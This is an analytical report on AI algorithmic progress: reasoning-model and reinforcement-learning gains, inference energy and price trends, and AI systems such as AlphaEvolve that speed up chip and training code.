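Software has a bigger role in the Rosetta Stone figures, where the rise in b accounts for 0.297 of the 0.55 that the best models gained each year, a little over half. The choice of end point may explain part of the difference. GPT-4.5 was a very large model that did not reason before answering, and Mertens and colleagues found it inefficient by OpenAI's own standards. The Rosetta Stone data continue to GPT-5 and include reasoning models, which reached higher scores without a similar increase in pretraining. OpenAI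 has also not published GPT-4.5's training computation, so the factor of 5,000 depends on an estimate.

In a February 2026 piece published by Epoch AI, Ho guesses that the computation needed for a given ability, counting all stages of training, falls about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. There is little public data on one of those stages, post-training. He points out that at that rate DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not seem different enough to explain that. He suspects that better data explains much of the gain, along with a few methods that help more in larger runs, but he is not sure that these add up to a factor of a million.

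More recent work has mostly reused the existing estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four of them into a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Its main source measures the computation needed to run a model, not to train it, so the lower figure does not contradict Ho's. For matching an earlier frontier model with less training computation, 10-fold a year is a reasonable central assumption. Forecasts of the frontier need a lower rate and have to count the growth in training computation separately. Mertens and colleagues and the Rosetta Stone paper put that rate at about 3- to 6-fold a year.

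## Post-training and reasoning models

After pretraining, a model can continue almost any text, but it may not follow instructions, use a calculator or work through a problem before answering. Developers add these abilities in post-training. The experiments on LSTMs and Transformers and the nanoGPT speedrun measured only pretraining, so they leave out any gains from post-training. Comparisons of released models include those gains, but they also attribute some of the gains from extra inference to more efficient training. Researchers isolate the contribution of post-training by estimating how much more pretraining would have produced the same ability.

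### Five kinds of enhancement

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the gains from post-training, using published test results. They included any technique that improves a trained model, even if it involves no further training, and sorted the techniques into five groups. The table gives one example from each.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Computation per answer |
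|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, which can use a calculator and a search engine | More than 20× on maths and factual questions | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Showing the model examples of step-by-step reasoning | More than 9× on many tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding (a program that organises many calls to a model) | LATS, which writes, tests and revises code | More than 10× on a coding test | None | About 80× |
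| Choice of solution | A second model picks the best of 100 attempts | More than 26× on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | About 10× on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of these gains are lower bounds. In the fourth row, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with a second model to check its work outscored the 175-billion-parameter version, which had no second model. The larger version took about 26 times as much training computation, so the gain is at least 26-fold. This kind of comparison cannot show how much larger the gain is.

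The gains also depend heavily on the test. Toolformer translated no better with access to a translation program, so its gain there is 1. Fine-tuning Google's PaLM model on scientific papers gave a gain of at least 67 on hard mathematics. When Davidson and colleagues instead fitted a straight line to the PaLM models' scores against the logarithm of computation, the gain on the MATH benchmark was 1,700. It reached 1.2 million when the model also took a majority vote among many answers. The researchers consider some of these figures implausibly high. If extra pretraining hardly raises a score, almost any other improvement is equivalent to an enormous amount of it.

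Using PaLM inflates the ninefold gain from step-by-step reasoning. Its largest version was trained on too little text for its size, so it benefited less from extra computation than a well-trained model would have. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models, and they also doubt that the gains from several techniques multiply.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

Prompting a model to reason step by step relies on skills it already has. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to improve those skills, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) describe a typical version of this training in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

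In each training step, the model makes 16 attempts at each of 48 mathematics problems. A correct final answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The program then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward for that problem

If four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The program adjusts the parameters so that tokens in correct attempts become more likely and those in wrong attempts less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Training therefore needs problems that the model solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues stop using a problem once the model solves it in at least 90% of attempts.

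Each attempt can be about 14,000 tokens long, so the model may have to write 11 million tokens in one step to get 768 right-or-wrong verdicts. The total computation was still small in early reasoning models. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the computation for its pretraining, on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. OpenAI then increased its reinforcement-learning computation more than tenfold between o1, its first reasoning model, and o3.

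### A gain of about ten times

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from reasoning models as a multiple of pretraining computation. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and pretraining computation of OpenAI's GPT models. For each reasoning model, they used the curve to find how much pretraining computation would match its score, then divided that amount by the pretraining computation of the ordinary model it was probably built on.

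By this method, reasoning gave o1 a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation with other versions of o1 and with o3 on two sets of competition mathematics. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude results ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10, and were broadly similar to those for OpenAI's models. Training the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more computation than training the ordinary ones.

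The pairings are guesses, since the companies have not said which model each reasoning model started from. The curve also probably rises too steeply and makes the gain from reasoning look too small, because newer GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more computation.

Reasoning helps most with mathematics and programming. Claude's gain was four times as large on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition, as on GPQA Diamond. In about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI tracks, reasoning models did essentially no better than ordinary ones. Reasoning brought little improvement in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. A later Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found faster progress on three measures dominated by mathematics and programming. It found no speed-up on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five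 attempts and no outside tools, although there was little earlier data for comparison.

Part of the gain comes from longer outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and turning on its "extended thinking" mode multiplied this by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute about half of the gain to training and half to extended thinking. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford interprets the same data differently in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). He finds that the new model was only slightly better than the old one at equal length, and that most of the improvement came from reasoning that was about 30 times as long. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the new model's answers were longer even with extended thinking turned off, so the share that Ho and Berg assign to training includes some extra length. On Ord's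 account, training still mattered because it taught the model to make good use of the longer reasoning.

### Fitted curves for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how ability grows with reinforcement-learning computation C. They found that the share of attempts that succeed, the pass rate, follows an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

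Here R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model had a ceiling of 0.61, and repeat runs suggested an error of ±0.02. In a separate set of runs, B was 2.01, which gives the following curve.

| Computation relative to C_mid | Share of the possible gain |
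|---|---|
| ¼ | 6% |
| ½ | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 4 | 94% |
| 10 | 99% |

Most of the gain comes within a narrow range of computation. Performance then approaches a ceiling, and only changes that raise the ceiling help further. In one experiment, using 32-bit numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The change has no defined compute-equivalent gain above 0.52, because the original method is not expected to reach those scores with any amount of computation. It made little difference once the rest of ScaleRL was in place. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised the ceiling but slowed progress at first, so a small experiment can favour a method with a lower ceiling.

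The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the results over the next 50,000. But this is only a twofold extrapolation, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a similar extrapolation with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and included other kinds of test. They compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler one in which each doubling of computation adds the same number of points. The two curves were nearly indistinguishable over the first 200 training steps. By step 350, after almost twice as much computation, a model trained only on mathematics was closer to the simpler curve, while one trained on mathematics and code had begun to level off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

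*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), which covers models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that larger models learn more from the same computation, though the gains shrink as size increases. Early in training, however, a 32-billion-parameter model was ahead of the 72-billion one at equal computation because it could complete more steps. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a large mixture-of-experts model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning computation.

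The measured gain also depends on how many attempts a model gets. Cheng and colleagues often found that post-training raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. The trained model used an average of 2.66 different strategies per problem, down from 3.24. On BoxNet, a planning task that the original model rarely solved, post-training raised both shares, from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Post-training can therefore be worth a lot of extra pretraining to someone who needs a correct answer on the first attempt, but can make the model less useful to someone who can check a thousand answers.

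### Ord's argument about learning per FLOP

Ord argues that reinforcement learning uses computation very inefficiently. A model can learn from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it writes thousands of tokens before it receives a single pass-or-fail result, which carries at most one bit of information. He estimates that the model receives less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

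His evidence on performance comes mainly from OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, using 100 times as much inference computation raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Later models fit this pattern. o3, trained with roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

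Ord combines this with two earlier estimates that 1,000 times as much inference is worth about 100 times as much training. An example from Davidson and colleagues agrees with that rate. In it, a small version of AlphaCode, a program-writing system, beat a version trained with 100 times as much computation when the small version could generate 1,000 times as many candidate programs. By these rates, a million-fold increase in reinforcement learning would be needed to match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would match about a 2.2-fold increase in pretraining.

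Scaling up reinforcement learning was still good value while it was a tiny part of the budget. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining, so a developer pays 9% more for a 2.2-fold gain. Once a developer spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point by July 2025. Ord concluded in November 2025 that there might be one or two more jumps before cheap scaling ended, and that most later gains would have to come from longer reasoning.

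Epoch AI also expected growth to slow but rated the returns more highly. Its *How far can reasoning models scale* identifies the total budget as the limit. If reasoning training grew tenfold every few months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in perhaps a year and then grow only as fast as they do, about fourfold a year. Another Epoch AI article, *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), states that tripling post-training had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining. By Ord's rates, tripling reinforcement learning is only about as useful as increasing pretraining 1.4-fold. Both figures are uncertain, because Epoch AI does not show how it derived its claim and Ord's rate is the product of rough estimates from different systems and tests.

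Two further objections limit Ord's argument. His rates describe what happens when a company scales up its existing methods, but Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods in both efficiency and performance ceiling. The number of bits is also a poor measure of their value. Ord notes that reinforcement learning has let systems find solutions beyond their training data, which imitating text may never do. Neither objection affects his narrower point that when reinforcement learning dominates the budget, a tenfold increase in it costs nearly ten times as much.

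### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely took less training computation than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on many useful tasks, including coding. Epoch AI attributes this to the tenfold gain from reasoning. In its illustration, GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million in pretraining and $2 million in post-training. With the new methods, the same $2 million of post-training could bring a model with only $20 million of pretraining to the same level. The total would fall from $202 million to $22 million, about a ninth as much. These amounts are illustrative and are not estimates of OpenAI's actual costs.

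OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI believes this would have taken too long. Reinforcement learning requires a lot of trial and error, each trial is slower and more expensive with a larger model, and suitable problems take time to collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were outperforming OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

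The saving applies only to the final training run. If experiments are counted, GPT-5 probably took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computation for research and development in 2024, with $9 billion projected for 2025.

### When longer answers use up the saving

A reasoning model saves training computation once but uses extra computation with every answer. The usual approximations are 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. The break-even point is

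answers = training computation saved ÷ extra computation per answer

In a hypothetical example, a reasoning model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If reasoning is equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, an ordinary model needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. If that increase is split evenly between size and data, the ordinary model has 3.16 times as many parameters and trains on 3.16 times as many tokens. The ordinary model generates 500 tokens per answer, and the reasoning model generates 30 times as many.

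| | Reasoning model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 100 billion | 316 billion |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Tokens written per answer | 15,000 | 500 |
| Computation per answer (FLOP) | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 3.2 × 10¹⁴ |

Reasoning saves 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP in training and adds 2.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per answer, so the added compute cancels the saving after about 4 billion answers. A service that gives 100 million answers a day would reach that point in 40 days. The calculation leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. If that equaled the compute used for pretraining, the break-even point would fall to 3.6 billion answers.

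The result is more sensitive to the size of the gain and the length of the reasoning.

| Gain from reasoning | 5,000 tokens per answer | 15,000 tokens per answer | 30,000 tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.9 billion answers | 0.85 billion | 0.41 billion |
| 10× | 16 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9 billion |
| 100× | Never | 59 billion | 24 billion |

In the "never" case, the ordinary model is ten times as large and writes a tenth as many tokens, so both models use the same computation per answer.

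An operator can also reserve long reasoning for hard questions. Suppose the smaller model can answer the easy ones adequately in 500 tokens. Each easy question then saves computation, because the smaller model needs less than a third as much per token. If fewer than about 7% of questions need long reasoning, answering questions never uses up the computation saved by training the smaller model.

The break-even point would probably come sooner if measured in energy, because chips do less useful work per joule when generating long answers than during training. The 2 FLOP approximation also omits the computation for attention over earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text.

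### Why there is no established yearly rate

To measure yearly progress in post-training, researchers would have to apply each year's best methods to the same pretrained model and allow the same number of tokens per answer. Davidson and colleagues left this to future work, and none of the later studies does it. Even the narrower question of how reinforcement learning scales has received little attention, according to *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026).

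The tenfold gain from reasoning does not provide an annual rate of improvement, because it describes a single change. The rate would be 10-fold a year if the gain were spread over one year and 3.2-fold a year if it were spread over two, and there is no clear reason to choose either period. Companies were also increasing their spending on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the computation used for post-training could grow tenfold every four months, or 1,000-fold a year. Improvements during such growth are weak evidence of how much the methods themselves improved.

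For some abilities, a compute-equivalent gain may not exist. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists reinforcement learning among the changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. Ho and Berg's calculation shows that this is too strong for tests on which a larger ordinary model could catch up, but they concede that a very large gain may imply a pretraining run that needs more text than is available.

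Broader measures of progress combine the effects of post-training with those of other improvements. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that its index of model ability rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards, with the change coming roughly when reasoning models appeared. The index does not convert points into FLOP or separate the effect of reasoning from that of larger budgets. According to the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, newer models in such comparisons are more likely to have had reasoning training, so a forecaster who starts from those catch-up rates has already counted some of the gain from post-training. A forecaster who starts from pretraining experiments can add a one-time gain of about tenfold for mathematics and similar tasks, along with the extra compute needed for longer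 answers.

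## The energy and price of running a model of fixed ability

A reasoning model uses extra computation for every answer, but this is less of a burden if the energy or price of an answer of given quality keeps falling. Estimates of the yearly decline range from 40% to 13-fold. They differ in whether they measure energy or price, and in whether they track the cheapest suitable model or average over all models on the market.

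### Accuracy per watt on local hardware

Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, studied models small enough to run on a personal computer or workstation. Their measure is

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power in watts

The researchers tested more than 20 models, each using at most 20 billion parameters per token, on over a million questions. About half the questions came from real ChatGPT conversations and most of the rest from a collection of reasoning problems. A chat answer counted as correct if a judging model rated it at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. To track progress, the researchers paired each year's best small model with a leading local chip. The power figures below are the success rate divided by intelligence per watt.

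| Year | Model and chip | Success rate | Accuracy per kilowatt | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.79 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 1.80 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS 120B on Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 4.18 | 171 W |

The total gain is 5.3-fold in two years, or 2.3-fold a year. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. Those factors match the rise in the success rate (71.3 ÷ 23.2) and the fall in average power (293 ÷ 171). The model factor therefore reflects more questions answered correctly, not a saving at fixed ability. Because the success rate is already 71.3%, even perfect accuracy would add only another factor of 1.4.

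Intelligence per watt doesn't account for time. A chip that takes ten times as long to answer at the same power scores the same but uses ten times the energy. Per joule, the gain is 18-fold, which the researchers split into a 3.1-fold gain from models and a 5.9-fold gain from hardware. They give the period as 16 months in one place and two years in another, so the yearly gain is either 8.7-fold or 4.2-fold.

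The hardware factor of 5.9 probably includes savings that came from the models. If the comparison uses the same pairs as the table, lower power accounts for a factor of 1.7 and faster answers for a factor of 3.4. But the M4 Max has the lowest memory bandwidth of the chips in the study, and bandwidth usually limits how fast a model generates text. GPT-OSS 120B uses about 5 billion parameters per token and Mixtral about 13 billion, so the newer model requires much less data to be read from memory for each token.

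The power readings cover only the AI chip, or only the graphics part of Apple's chip. They come from software and can be wrong by 10–15%. The main tests also ran one question at a time, which is realistic for a laptop but not for a data centre. On cloud chips, running 64 questions at once gave 11 to 20 times as much accuracy per joule as running one.

### The price of a fixed test score

Prices cover many more models than energy measurements do. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run three benchmarks on models available between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then fitted

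ln(price) = constant + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × years

The coefficient c gives the change in price at a constant score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) a year. The main results use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

These prices fell about 5-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 12-fold on a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the estimate was also about 5-fold, but it is based on 13 data points and has an interval from 0.7 to 32. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the range as 5- to 10-fold.

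A price can fall because sellers accept lower margins, because chips get cheaper or because each answer takes less computation. To isolate the effect of less computation, the researchers first kept only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies host these models, so competition should keep prices near cost. The researchers then adjusted for the fall in hardware prices.

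| Yearly fall in price (90% interval) | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight, after removing hardware | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a competition effect of 1.2 on one test and 2.5 on the other. Such a large difference suggests that the first step removes more than margins. For example, closed models may have improved faster in mathematics for technical reasons.

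The hardware step contains a small error. It multiplies the open-weight figures by 0.7, on the grounds that hardware costs fall 30% a year. But the trend it relies on, which Epoch AI calculated from inflation-adjusted server prices, is a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. That lowers the cost of a given amount of computation by 23% a year, so the multiplier should be about 0.77 (1/1.3).

A newer Epoch AI series weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it. It shows performance per dollar rising 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then grew at a rate close to doubling each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to dominate sales.

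| Assumed yearly rise in performance per dollar | Remainder, GPQA Diamond | Remainder, mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.5× | 3.6× |
| 43% (implied by multiplying by 0.7) | 3.2× | 3.3× |
| 49% | 3.1× | 3.1× |
| 66% | 2.8× | 2.8× |
| 100% | 2.3× | 2.3× |

The last row probably overstates how fast hardware improves. Cloud companies keep chips for years, so the chips that serve customers improve more slowly than the newest purchases. The estimate of about 3-fold holds for plausible hardware trends.

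The estimated fall in price depends much more on which models the regression includes. When it includes all open-weight models, not just those on the frontier of price and score, the price of a given score on GPQA Diamond falls only 1.2-fold a year, and no fall remains after the hardware adjustment. The researchers suggest that developers of the models off the frontier had other goals, such as speed.

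*The Price of Progress* cites the factor of 3.1 from *Intelligence per Watt* as similar to its own figure of 3-fold a year, but the two figures don't corroborate each other. The factor of 3.1 covers two years, so it is about 1.8-fold a year, and it measures a rise in accuracy rather than a fall in cost.

### Techniques that make answers cheaper

The remainder, about 3-fold a year, includes everything that reduces the hardware time an answer needs. The simplest way to reduce it is to use a smaller model, which needs less arithmetic and memory for each token. Developers maintain the smaller model's ability with better data, longer training and distillation.

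An operator can also save energy by sending only hard questions to a large model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions, using four small models on M4 Max chips and Qwen3-235B on an H200. A router that chose correctly 80% of the time used 64% less energy than sending everything to the large model, and a perfect router used 80% less. The saving would be smaller compared with a busy data centre, which would run the large model with bigger batches than the simulation's 16.

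Mixture-of-experts models save arithmetic on every token. When the chip serves only one user, it also fetches only the few sub-networks that the token uses. In a large batch, different tokens use different sub-networks, so the chip has to fetch most of them and the saving is mainly in arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open models, mixture-of-experts models were usually the cheapest way to reach high scores on GPQA Diamond, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have had better data.

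Shorter number formats reduce the bytes that a chip must fetch. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that each step down in precision, to as low as 4 bits, cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Halving the length of each number only halves the memory traffic, so something else must have contributed. In the H100 and B200 tests, however, 8-bit models used more energy than 16-bit ones in small batches, so the saving evidently depends on how well the software handles the format. Epoch AI's newer series multiplies a chip's operations by their length in bits, so it does not count shorter numbers in themselves as a hardware gain. When the hardware figure comes from that series, the saving from shorter formats stays in the 3-fold remainder.

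Speculative decoding lets a model produce several tokens for each fetch of its parameters. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It keeps them up to the first mistake and then adds one token of its own. If each guess has a probability *a* of being accepted, independently of the others, and the small model makes *k* guesses, then

average tokens per pass = (1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

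In speculative decoding, with four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, the large model produces 3.4 tokens per pass instead of one. Some models make the guesses themselves, as in SemiAnalysis's B300 tests. The method works best when the chip is waiting for data from memory and has spare computing capacity. In a very large batch, checking wrong guesses takes capacity from other users.

### Energy per Gemini prompt

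A falling price doesn't show how much energy an answer uses. In August 2025 Google published a measurement from its own data centres, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*. The median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, or about 860 joules, 33 times less than a year earlier.

Google counted the energy used by the AI chips, by the processors and memory of the servers around them, and by idle machines kept ready for surges in demand, as well as the data centre's cooling and power losses. It left out training, the network between the data centre and the user, and the user's device. Counting only the active AI chips would have given a figure of 0.10 watt-hours, so the choice of what to count alone changes the result by a factor of 2.4.

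The 33-fold fall is not a gain at fixed ability, because the median depends on what people ask and which model Google uses to answer. If Google moved easy questions to a smaller model, or users began asking more short questions, the median would fall even if no model became more efficient. A median is also a poor guide to long reasoning tasks, which may use far more energy than a typical prompt.

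### Cheaper tokens and costlier tasks

Companies usually charge by the token, and that price has dropped sharply. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, which cites Stanford's AI Index, the price of a million tokens at the level of GPT-3.5 went from $20 in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. But the cost of a task is

cost per task = price per token × tokens per task

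If the price per token falls 40%, a task still costs more when the model writes more than 1.67 times as many tokens. Reasoning models can write 10 or 20 times as many.

Leading models have become more expensive to run even though tokens have become cheaper, because the models are larger and their answers are longer. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running these models on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

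Some of the progress in test scores came from spending more on each answer. Among models on the frontier of price and score, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast once the regression held cost constant, while progress on mock AIME was only about 15% slower. Among the record-setting models alone, progress on GPQA Diamond was the same with and without the adjustment, but there were only seven of them.

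Once an ability exists, the extra cost of long reasoning may be temporary. Epoch AI makes this point in reply to Toby Ord, who had argued that inference costs are a lasting burden because they recur with every use. If reasoning makes an answer 30 times as expensive and the cost of an answer of that quality then falls 10-fold a year, the increase disappears in about 18 months. If the cost falls 5-fold a year, this takes about 25 months.

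Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought*, an Epoch AI report, that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen even faster, by 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The estimate tracks the cheapest way to reach each score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, as Roodman and Bye (2026) explain in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

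The price of a given ability falls faster when the ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that costs fall about 66% a quarter when a benchmark score first becomes possible and 32% a quarter two years later, equivalent to 75-fold and 4.7-fold a year. One explanation in the Epoch AI report is that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra until others catch up, so the early fall would partly reflect shrinking profit margins. Tuning for well-known benchmarks may also exaggerate the fall.

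### An index of the whole market

Tracking the cheapest model at a fixed ability shows what a buyer could pay by switching at every opportunity. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) instead builds a price index for the whole market in text and code models, like those that statistical agencies use for computers. It uses 21,024 list prices and a scale of ability based on 4,605 benchmark scores.

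An index that follows each model's own price from month to month fell just 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They release a better one at a similar price, and such an index misses that improvement. Zhu therefore fitted

ln(price per token) = constant + b × ability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price changes at constant ability. They fell by 0.51 a year, which is a price drop of about 40% (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average list price rose 7% a year, so the whole decline came from more able models. The decline happened in steps, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the market. The month effects did not fall from January to July 2026.

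A fall of 40% a year is a factor of only 1.7, far below Roodman's 13. Zhu's main index gives every listing equal weight, including expensive models that few people use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, a related index fell 7-fold in a year, or about 21-fold when weighted by tokens used. Zhu cautions that this subset covers one marketplace and one year. In the full data, even the lowest price among models that met the January 2025 standard for the top quarter of ability fell only 2.3-fold a year, so averaging doesn't explain the whole gap.

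Zhu found signs that six of the ten benchmarks linking older and newer models may have leaked into training data. Removing them hardly changed the ranking of models, but it changed the distances between them on the ability scale. The estimated fall ranges from 29% to 59% a year, depending on whether the scale includes those six benchmarks and how the index treats errors in the ability scores.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. The first version of the paper reported a result, but the November 2026 version withdraws it because the data do not show whether the price rose or fell.

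| Method and period | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One regression for all months, from April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| Rolling 7-month windows, from September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| Rolling 13-month windows, from March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

All three series end in July 2026. Their main weakness is that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis measured the token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest way to reach some score in Epoch AI's data, so they can't be used to test the 13-fold estimate. Settling the question would require monthly token counts.

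## AI systems that speed up their own development

People designed most of the chips, training methods and serving software behind the gains so far, but AI systems now do some of this work. The phrase "self-improving AI" can refer to at least three things: a model learning from data it generated, an AI agent rewriting training code or chip code to make it run faster, or AI carrying out much of a laboratory's research, including choosing experiments.

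"Recursive self-improvement" is just as ambiguous. METR (2026) notes that some people use the term whenever AI contributes to better AI. Others reserve it for AI that develops its successors without human help, or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential.

### Learning from self-generated data

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems is a common example, because the model trains on its own attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, this training raised a model's first-attempt success rate on the planning task BoxNet from 3.8% to 9.9%.

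Khatri and colleagues found that a model's performance tends to approach a ceiling as more compute is spent on reinforcement learning. They raised the ceiling by changing the training program, and AI agents can now make some changes of this kind.

### AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe the search as a cycle:

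1. A person supplies instructions, a program to start from and an evaluator, which checks and scores each candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and builds a prompt from them.
3. Gemini models propose changes to the code. Gemini Flash, the faster model, supplies a wide range of ideas, and the more powerful Gemini Pro supplies more considered ones.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new program.
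5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again from step 2.

AlphaEvolve also keeps a variety of programs in its database, because a database of only the highest scorers could soon fill with near copies of one program. It does this, for example, by letting separate groups of programs evolve on "islands" or by keeping good programs of different lengths and complexity.

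Google DeepMind reported these results in May 2025:

| What AlphaEvolve changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| A matrix-multiplication kernel used by Gemini | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Job scheduling in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average |
| A FlashAttention kernel | Up to 32.5% faster |
| An arithmetic circuit for a future TPU | Unnecessary bits removed, with no figure for speed or energy |

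Amdahl's law explains why a 23% faster kernel saved only 1% of the training time. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times as fast, then

new time ÷ old time = (1 − p) + p ÷ s

With *s* at 1.23, a 1% saving means the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5%.

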